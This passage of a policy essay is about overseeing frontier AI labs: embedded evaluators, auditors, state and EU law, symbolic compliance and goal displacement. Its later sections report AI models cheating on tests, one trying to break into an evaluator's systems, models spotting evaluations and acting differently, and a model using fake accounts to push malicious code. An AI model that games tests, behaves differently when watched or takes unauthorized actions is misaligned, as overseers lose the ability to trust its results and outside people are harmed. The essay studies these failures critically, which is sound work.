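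Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo assessor that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. If the engineer isn't on a pre-approved list, the assessor has to bring in OpenAI before they can discuss it properly. To publish the claim, Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI or independent proof, such as the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to make the statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable.

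These rules give OpenAI some protection against gossip and misunderstanding, which is reasonable to want. They also mean that an employee with something embarrassing to report has to be willing to let the company find out.

Critics mostly object that none of this resembles what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots." Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

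OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. It has a fair point about standards. It could also have argued that evaluators work with several rival labs, which is a good reason not to let them read everything. But Altman presumably knew that in September. A company that promises "employee-like access" and then needs tighter limits should say it has changed the promise.

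Within three weeks, one of the assessors, Apollo, was also complaining. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterization of the initial access and said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale judged the access too limited to test the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

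The talks had not finished by December 5, so OpenAI may yet give Apollo what it expected. But embedded assessors can't compel a lab to do anything. Their only real leverage is going public, and Chen objected when Apollo did. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its conditions and limitations an essential part of the agreement, and this dispute is a good argument for that view. Transluce has a similar right and will publish a list of what it asked for, what OpenAI approved and what OpenAI refused, so the public will know about any refusals.

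Anthropic started earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's commitment as voluntary and unilateral and says embedded evaluators have begun work. A METR assessment published on November 5 examined how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. It has already caused the company some discomfort and led to calls for new regulation. Publishing an unwelcome finding is better evidence of independence than a promise of access, although it doesn't prove that Anthropic's evaluators can see everything they need.

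Both companies can still end their arrangements at any time. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it hopes to return for a larger assessment in early 2027, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Amodei wants legislation on embedded evaluators. Such a law could remove this problem if it also prevented labs from choosing their evaluators.

The assessors' findings also need to affect decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight. A lab could deal with this by listing certain findings as defeaters in its safety case, such as a METR finding that a model had repeatedly evaded its monitors during training.

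### Auditors and the White House Accord

An auditor compares an organization's records with a standard and signs an opinion. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which can make the audits unreliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with 473 industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, even though true emissions were typically higher.

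For a randomly chosen group of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. It also concerned smoke and wastewater, which a second inspector can measure again in an afternoon, while checking an auditor's opinion about a model's motives would take much longer.

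The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on auditors too. AI companies signed these voluntary commitments with President Trump on September 29, 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Amodei writes that the Accord also encouraged steps similar to embedding evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

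This gives outsiders two dates to watch, more than most safety promises do. But the companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and until the standards exist, an auditor can check only whether a company did what it said it would. The Gujarat results suggest that the companies should pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. Nobody can fine a company for breaking a voluntary commitment, though the president can put pressure on it.

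The Accord may also have made a stronger promise easier to forget. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. But OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier promise, which the assessments don't fulfill.

### What the law can enforce

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model, send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or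 serious injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The law mostly leaves the content of the framework to the company, so a lab that promises very little can comply easily, and promising more adds legal risk. Only the attorney general can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each, except that a whistleblower who suffers retaliation can also sue.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

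European regulators have more power. The EU AI Act sets legal duties for general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Companies can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, but they must still comply with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and restrict models or withdraw them from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

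The size of the fine makes a large difference. Suppose that a lab has $20 billion in annual revenue and that postponing a release would cost it $10 million a day. California's maximum fine for one violation equals the cost of a delay of less than two and a half hours:

$1 million / $10 million per day = 0.1 days, or 2.4 hours

The maximum European fine would be 3% of $20 billion, or $600 million, which equals the cost of a 60-day delay. If the lab thinks it has only a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the expected fine equals about 14 minutes of delay in California and six days in Europe. A lab that cared only about money would hardly notice the Californian fine. It might still fear bad publicity, and anyone suing it for something else could use a finding that it had broken its own safety rules.

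California's law, SB 53, had an early test in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI treated it as its first model with "high" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it wrote for itself. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without the safeguards the policy required against the model itself misbehaving.

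OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require these safeguards only when high cybersecurity capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law and planned to clarify the policy. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no fine appears to have become public since.

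OpenAI may well have meant its sentence the way it now reads it. But a company that breaks its own rule on one reading and then says it meant another is effectively acting as its own judge. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. A similar rule for safety frameworks would give labs a strong reason to write clearly. SB 53 doesn't include one, so the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the stricter reading was correct.

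Courts can also hear cases from people whom SB 53 doesn't mention. Investors can sue a public company if a materially misleading statement about safety costs them money, which now matters for Anthropic because it has sold shares to the public. However, these suits compensate people for a fall in the share price. A lie that endangered the public but left the share price alone would be of little interest to a securities lawyer. (State attorneys general can separately enforce the charitable purpose of OpenAI's nonprofit.)

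### Why labs publish a second safety document

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two safety documents, one to comply with the law and one setting out what they say they aim to do. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. OpenAI (2026) announced its equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, about three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. It states that it is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of a fuller document required by the European Code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework continues separately and covers practices that go beyond the law.

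OpenAI has a respectable reason for this. The governance framework defines a severe risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which closely follows SB 53. The Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold, so a single document would have to use two definitions. Safety researchers also want to try out new rules, and they will try fewer if every experiment becomes a legal duty.

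But this arrangement means a regulator can't easily enforce the company's more ambitious promises. If the Preparedness Framework requires a safeguard that the governance framework leaves out, OpenAI could skip it without clearly breaking the document that counts under SB 53. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on a sentence in the Preparedness Framework, so it would be harder to bring today, whether or not OpenAI intended this when it separated the two documents.

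The enforceable parts of the governance framework are mostly about paperwork. OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least every 12 months, publishing material changes within 30 days, and deciding every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. An attorney general could easily prove that it had missed one of these deadlines. OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed "acceptable risk levels" unless it adds enough safeguards. An attorney general would struggle to prove a violation of that commitment, because the framework doesn't define an acceptable level and relies on a "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

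OpenAI promises to document why a model's risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". If OpenAI published these conditions, known as defeaters, outsiders could watch for them.

SB 53 does cover the voluntary documents in one way, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. If OpenAI claimed to have applied a safeguard from its Preparedness Framework when it hadn't, the attorney general could sue over the claim. But a company has a defense if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith, and openly abandoning a promise doesn't count as a false statement. This makes Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, Altman's pledge of employee-like access and the Accord hard to enforce as promises. A regulator could narrow the gap by requiring each company to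 list in the legal document every safety commitment it has made elsewhere and state whether it considers each one binding.

### Symbolic compliance

Symbolic compliance means adopting offices, policies or procedures that signal compliance without changing what the organization does. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how it happens in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), a study of American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The act banned employment discrimination but left much doubt about what counted as discrimination. Edelman argued that such laws encourage symbolic compliance because they are ambiguous, they emphasize procedures over results, and the government enforces them weakly.

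Edelman used a national survey of 346 organizations to model how quickly different kinds of employer created special offices or written rules for equal opportunity. Employers more exposed to public and legal scrutiny, such as government bodies, tended to adopt them sooner. As more employers did the same, an equal opportunity office came to look like the normal way to obey the law, even though the law didn't require one.

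That pattern fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that the offices were just for show. Edelman measured when employers created the offices, not whether discrimination fell afterward. An employer under scrutiny could have created one because it wanted to obey the law and didn't know how else to start.

Edelman's later work is more worrying because it suggests that courts may not fix this problem. Employers' lawyers cited these offices and procedures as evidence of fair treatment. For *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and four colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions and found that judges became more likely over time to treat the existence of such structures as a sign of compliance, without asking whether they worked. Judges deferred most when the plaintiff had little power and when the case depended on something about the employer that judges couldn't observe.

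In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled that an employer can defend itself against certain harassment claims by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure. This gives employers a stronger reason to have a procedure than to make sure employees trust it.

AI safety law has all three features Edelman identified. "Acceptable risk" is at least as vague as "discrimination", SB 53 consists largely of procedures, and enforcement has hardly started. A judge also can't observe whether a model is safe. If a case reaches court after an accident, the lab will be able to show a safety committee, a framework, a hotline and a signed audit, and the judge may find it much easier to confirm that these exist than to decide whether they had any effect.

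Labs have a mixed record on such promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies accepted eight voluntary commitments drawn up by the Biden White House, on matters such as outside testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

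Those zeros may exaggerate the problem, because a company could have good security without disclosing anything about it. High scores can understate the problem, since a score based on public disclosures would not have revealed how little computing power OpenAI's Superalignment team received. The researchers recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment and that governments write verifiable commitments.

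### When symbolic offices gain real power

Offices that begin as symbols sometimes become useful. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, 2006) compared the diversity programs of 708 private workplaces with federal data on who held management jobs between 1971 and 2002. Diversity training and rating managers on diversity did the least to increase the share of women and Black Americans in management. Making someone responsible, through a committee, a full-time staff member or a plan with assigned duties, was most effective. Training also worked better in workplaces that had done this. The workplaces chose their own programs, so this wasn't an experiment, but it suggests that an office can matter a great deal if someone in it is accountable for the result.

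Regulators can help too. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to do so when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records were less likely to follow through. Voluntary commitments may therefore be worth having, but mainly when an inspector is likely to visit anyway. This is a good argument for treating the Accord as an addition to regulation rather than a replacement for it.

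A symbolic rule can also become real when someone new takes it literally. The sociologist Tim Hallett described an American elementary school where official accountability rules had made little difference in the classroom until a new principal began to enforce them. Teachers who were used to running their own classrooms were deeply upset, and many fought the enforcement. A lab that suddenly gave its safety office real authority could expect a similar reaction from its engineers, which is one reason to make the change well before a major launch.

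Outsiders can't see most of what happens in a lab, but several signs help to separate an office with power from one without it:

- It has stopped or delayed something expensive, and the lab can say what and for how long.
- It can get logs and documents without asking the team it is checking.
- Someone other than the executives it checks decides its budget and who works there.
- It has published findings that embarrassed the lab, and it still has the same access afterward.
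- When it objects and executives overrule it, they have to give written reasons to the board.
- Employees bring it problems. A hotline that receives no calls in a large company more likely means that nobody trusts it than that nothing is wrong.

None of these is conclusive. A lab could stage a short delay to look responsible, and an office might never block a release because engineers fix everything it complains about beforehand. The second possibility is easy to check if the office records what it asked engineers to change and whether they did.

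OpenAI's embedded assessments show some of these signs and lack others. Transluce can take its complaints to a committee that can stop a release, and OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce's staff. But OpenAI decides what Transluce sees and approves the people it sends. Apollo has publicly criticized its access before finishing its work, so whether OpenAI widens that access or lets the pilot lapse will show a good deal about how much power it meant to give up.

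## When the measure replaces the purpose

A lab can write a complete goal, let outsiders check it, and still find a few years later that meeting it no longer makes anyone safer. Sociologists call this goal displacement, when a means or a measure replaces the purpose it should serve. It can happen without anyone lying or making an obviously bad decision.

Suppose a lab wants its monitor to catch real attacks, so it adopts the miss rate on planted attacks as a proxy and ties bonuses to it. Engineers focus on the kinds of attack that testers like to plant, since that lowers the miss rate fastest. Two years later the miss rate is 1%, the people who chose the measure have left, and nobody asks whether real attacks would resemble the planted ones.

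### How a means becomes an end

Robert Merton described the process in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), though he wrote about rules rather than numbers. An organization needs its staff to act reliably, so it teaches them to follow the rules closely, and in time following the rules becomes an end in itself. When a case comes up that the people who wrote the rules never imagined, the staff can't adapt. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Richard Byrd over the South Pole in 1929. American citizenship required five years of continuous residence. The Labor Department ruled that Balchen had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone with an American expedition on a ship flying the American flag.

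In *Goal Displacement and the Intangibility of Organizational Goals* (1968), W. Keith Warner and A. Eugene Havens argued that intangible goals are the easiest to displace. A church that wants to save souls can't tell how many it saved last year, but it knows how many people came on Sunday and what the new roof cost, so it gradually pays more attention to attendance and the building. Warner and Havens didn't test this claim, but it fits AI labs well. "Safe superintelligence" is a highly intangible goal, and more tangible ones, such as revenue and leaderboard rank, can displace it. Setting tangible safety goals is the obvious remedy, though a lab can also end up pursuing those measures instead of safety itself.

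### What targets did to public services

In the late 1940s the sociologist Peter Blau spent several months watching interviewers at a state employment agency, which he described in *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955). The agency had once judged its interviewers by how many interviews they conducted. An interviewer who spent an afternoon finding work for someone hard to place got credit for only one interview, so staff favored people they could deal with quickly. The agency then began counting eight things, including referrals, placements and the share of interviews that led to a job.

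Interviewers did place more people after that. But they also found that when a factory had laid a worker off for a few days, they could phone the factory, write up the old job as a vacancy, and count the worker's return as a placement. Some hid job openings from their colleagues. Blau studied a single agency, so his study is better evidence of how displacement works than of how common it is.

*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) uses records from many agencies that trained poor Americans under the Job Training Partnership Act. Agencies could earn bonuses based on how many trainees had a job on the day they officially left the program, and the agency chose that day, up to 90 days after the training ended. Suppose ten trainees finish in March and five have jobs. The agency signs those five out immediately, before any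 of them can lose the job. It keeps the other five enrolled, and if two of them find work for even a week, it signs them out during that week. Its success rate rises from 50% to 70%, although the training is the same. The paper found that agencies did time departures strategically, and that this seems to have made the training less effective.

The veterans' hospital in Phoenix went further and falsified its waiting times. From 2011 the Department of Veterans Affairs aimed to see patients within 14 days, and waiting times counted toward managers' bonuses and raises. In 2014 the department's inspector general checked a sample of 226 patients who had been waiting for a first primary care appointment:

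| | Hospital's figures | Inspector general's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
| Waited more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |

One method was to find an open slot, ask the patient whether it was acceptable, and record that date as the one the patient had wanted, so the recorded wait was zero days. About 1,700 other veterans were waiting but were not on the official list. The inspector general later identified 28 patients with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died, but could not establish that the delays had caused their deaths. Congress's auditors had warned in 2012 that the department's reported waiting times were unreliable.

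Targets did harm in these three cases, but they can also do good, and the English health service is the best evidence of that. From 2001 the government rated hospitals, and later ambulance services, from zero to three stars, largely on a few key targets. It publicly named those with no stars as failing, and their chief executives could lose their jobs.

Ambulance services across the United Kingdom had a target of reaching 75% of possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but the penalties for missing it differed by country. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compared the results. England and Wales had the same deadline for meeting the target, but England, the only country to include it in published ratings, was also the only one to meet it. Some English services had previously reached about 40% of these calls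 in time. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency rooms also fell, from 23% in 2002 to about 5% in the spring of 2004, according to the National Audit Office, even though more people were coming in.

Shame seems to explain much of the effect. Bevan and Hamblin also describe an experiment with 24 hospitals in Wisconsin, in which researchers published quality rankings for some, sent them privately to the managers of others, and gave the rest none. The hospitals with public rankings made significantly greater efforts to improve, even though patients didn't leave the badly ranked ones.

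But English managers gamed their targets as well. Inspectors found signs that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Services also differed in which calls they classed as life-threatening, a category that covered fewer than 10% of emergency calls in some places and more than half in others. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until they could be sure of treating them within four hours. Bristol Eye Hospital met the target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The hospital's clinical director told Parliament that at least 25 patients had lost some vision as a result.

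On balance the ambulance target probably did more good than harm, since an average improvement that large would be hard to fake entirely. What the government couldn't do was tell real improvements from false ones by looking at the reported figures. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, list four possibilities when an organization reports that it has met its targets:

1. It is doing well at everything.
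2. It is doing well at what the government measures and badly at what it doesn't, as in Bristol.
3. It has hit the number and missed the point. Family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, so many stopped taking bookings more than 48 hours ahead.
4. It has missed the target and hidden the fact, as in Phoenix.

A lab's safety report has the same problem. If it lists twelve targets and marks them all as met, readers need other information to tell which of the four they are looking at.

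### Four ways a proxy can fail

How to fix a failed measure depends on why it failed. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies the ways this can happen. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who concluded from Britain's failed money-supply targets that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.

The proxy may have been a poor match from the start. Suppose a lab trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best score on a safety test, but half the variation in scores is luck. The best of twenty will typically score about 1.87 standard deviations above average. If both the luck and the real differences follow a bell curve, its true safety will be only half as far above average:

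expected true safety = score × (real variation / total variation) = 1.87 × 0.5 ≈ 0.93

The more versions the lab compares, the more the winner's score will overstate how good it is. The lab can fix this fairly easily by testing the winner again on new questions.

Other proxies work over the ordinary range and break down at the extremes. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained other models to imitate its ratings, and then selected the answers that the imitators rated highest. At first the true rating rose along with the imitators' rating. As they selected harder, the imitators' rating kept rising while the true one leveled off and then fell. The curve that fit was

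true gain = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the model from its starting point, and a and b are constants. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b. A lab facing this kind of failure should optimize the proxy less and occasionally compare it with the goal it stands for.

In other cases, changing the proxy doesn't change its cause. Calls to a staff hotline are a sign of trust, but if executives require every manager to call twice a year, the number of calls will go up without any increase in trust. Before setting a target, a lab should ask whether what it measures contributes to safety or is only a symptom of it.

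Finally, someone may game the proxy, including the AI model itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. One test was impossible to solve because of a configuration error, and the model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its detector may miss some cases. Better questions won't fix this, since a capable model can look for weaknesses in those too.

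### Safety benchmarks that tracked capability

In 2024 many safety benchmarks were poor matches of the first kind. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could score well on them just by being more capable. They combined several dozen models' scores on twelve general benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into a single capability score for each model. This score captured about 71% of the variation among chat models. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

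| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text games | −49.9% |
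| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. A lab that made a high ETHICS score its safety goal could therefore expect to meet it by training a bigger model. More capable models did worse on the measures with negative numbers at the bottom, so capability alone wouldn't have achieved goals based on those measures.

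The choice of formula can matter as much as the subject. A well-calibrated model is one whose confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower is better. Take one model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, and another that is always completely certain and right 90% of the time:

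cautious model: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

overconfident model: 0.9 × (1 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0 − 1)² = 0.10

The first model is perfectly calibrated, and the second claims certainty but is wrong one time in ten. The second still gets a much better Brier score because the formula also rewards accuracy. In the 2024 data, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5% on language tasks. A measure of calibration error alone correlated at 20.1%.

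Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Their example is BBQ, a test of social bias with one set of ambiguous questions and another that gives enough information to answer correctly. The second set is mainly a comparison for the first, and scores on it have a 76.8% correlation with capability, but developers including Google DeepMind reported those scores as a safety result.

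Dan Hendrycks, one of the paper's senior researchers, also helped create ETHICS, so the criticism isn't partisan. It does have limits: the models were small by today's standards, and the correlations may have changed. A more capable model may also actually be safer in some respects, such as by making fewer mistakes with drug doses. But the lab would have gotten that improvement anyway, so it is weak evidence that the lab's safety work is succeeding.

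Later benchmarks took this problem into account. The following year, some of the same researchers released MASK, the honesty test that xAI adopted, and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Before adopting any safety score as a target, a lab can calculate the score's correlation with capability in an afternoon, and it should publish the result next to the target.

### Tests that models recognize

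A capability benchmark at least measures something the model still has after the test, but a behavioral test may not if the model can detect that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from showing almost none to nearly the American level within months. The Singapore laboratory that measured this used a popular Anthropic test in which the model faces a threat to its goals or its continued operation. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

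In one set of tests that AISI reported in December 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) also recounts this result. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

Suppose a model goes through 1,000 such tests without misbehaving. By the rule of three, its failure rate in tests is below about 0.3%. But if it suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 show how it acts when it suspects nothing. From those 40, we can only conclude that its failure rate in such cases is below about 7%, a bound more than twenty times weaker. Even that bound assumes that the 40 tests were typical and that the model didn't leave any suspicions out of its reasoning.

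This is only the worst case, because a model can suspect it is being tested and still do what it would have done anyway. The evidence on how often awareness changes behavior is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models on their best behavior would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was measuring changed the results a lot, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

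A small experiment on LessWrong supports the same conclusion. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in a scenario that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, and the model cheated 34% of the time. With one extra line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The line revealed what the test measured as well as that it was a test, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's. The experiment covers a single scenario, though, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

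Anthropic has looked inside its models for the same effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of a test shaped a real choice the model made in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's. Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. To its credit, Anthropic lists among the limitations in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

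The possibility that models recognize tests already makes good results hard to interpret. During AISI's cybersecurity testing, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better when AISI and Anthropic investigated, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test. The same doubt applies to a report, covered in Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex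 tasks. Improvement from better training would be a real success, while improvement from test awareness would be the third of Bevan and Hood's possibilities, in which the target is met but its purpose isn't.

A lab should be wary of making a good score on a behavioral test its goal. If it keeps adjusting its training until the score improves, it may be selecting for models that recognize the test rather than models that behave better, and the score would look the same in both cases. Failures are still informative, because there are few innocent explanations for a model misbehaving even when it detects signs of a test. A lab can safely promise to stop when a model fails such a test, but it shouldn't promise that a model is safe because it passed.

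### Signs that a measure is failing

Results often bunch just on the right side of a limit. This threshold effect, as Bevan and Hood call it, appears when people below the standard scramble to reach it and people above it relax. One model scoring 49% against a limit of 50%, as Grok 4.1 did, could be a coincidence, but five in a row would not be. Labs also have reasons to avoid finding that a model has crossed a threshold. A related sign is a lab that always beats its targets by a little. Soviet factory directors learned to exceed the plan by 5% but never by 25%, because planners would base the next year's target on that year's output.

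Definitions also tend to drift, and the English ambulance services showed how much room a category can leave for interpretation. If the share of incidents that a lab classifies as "critical" falls from 30% to 10% while the total stays the same, someone should reread a sample of the incidents it downgraded.

A more technical sign is that the measure stops tracking other evidence of the same thing. In a 2008 paper, Courty and Marschke built a general test on this idea. They compared how closely a measure tracked the real goal before and after rewards depended on it, and found evidence of distortion in the job training program. A lab could run the same comparison on its monitor. If the miss rate on planted attacks used to fall when outside experts found fewer ways past the monitor, and now falls regardless of what they find, the engineers are probably tuning the monitor to the planted attacks.

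The simplest check is to ask a few people who work toward the target what it is for. If they can give the current figure but can't explain the target's purpose, Merton's process is well under way.

### Remedies and what they cost

Hiding the measure works because nobody can aim at a test they haven't seen. But outsiders can't check a secret measure, and the lab loses some of the motivation a public target provides. A reasonable compromise is to publish the goal and the limit while an outside body keeps the questions and releases them once they are out of use. With a model, hiding the questions isn't enough, because it may recognize that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the model works as a research assistant inside an AI lab. AISI built a tool that imitates this work realistically, and models considered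 much less often that they might be in a test than they did with the standard software. Making tests this realistic takes a lot of engineering, and the next model may be better at recognizing them.

Rotating the test requests every quarter prevents people from tuning a system to a fixed set, but makes trends harder to follow. If outside attackers succeed with 16 of 400 requests in one quarter and 24 of 400 in the next, the safeguards may have weakened or the new requests may have been harder to block. The lab can find out which by running both sets on the same model whenever it switches, which doubles the testing that quarter.

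A paired measure should track whatever is most likely to suffer when staff pursue the first one. Bristol Eye Hospital needed a target for follow-up appointments alongside the one for new patients. A lab that counts how many dangerous requests its model blocks should also count how many harmless ones it refuses. But every extra measure takes time to collect and gives staff another thing to game, as Blau's agency found with its eight, and a long list makes it unclear which measure matters. Two or three for each goal is probably the limit. Weakening the rewards may do more good than adding a fourth, as the multitask model implies.

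Outside sampling seems the most valuable of these remedies because it doesn't rely on the organization's own figures. A sample of just 226 patients was enough to show that the Phoenix hospital's reported waiting times were false. At a lab, an outsider could draw a few hundred records of real work at random and compare them with the test results. OpenAI has begun its own tracking of the gap between tests and real use, which is a good start. Outside sampling has drawbacks, though. The outsider needs access to the lab's records, customers lose some privacy, and a sample of real use can reveal harm only after it has begun.

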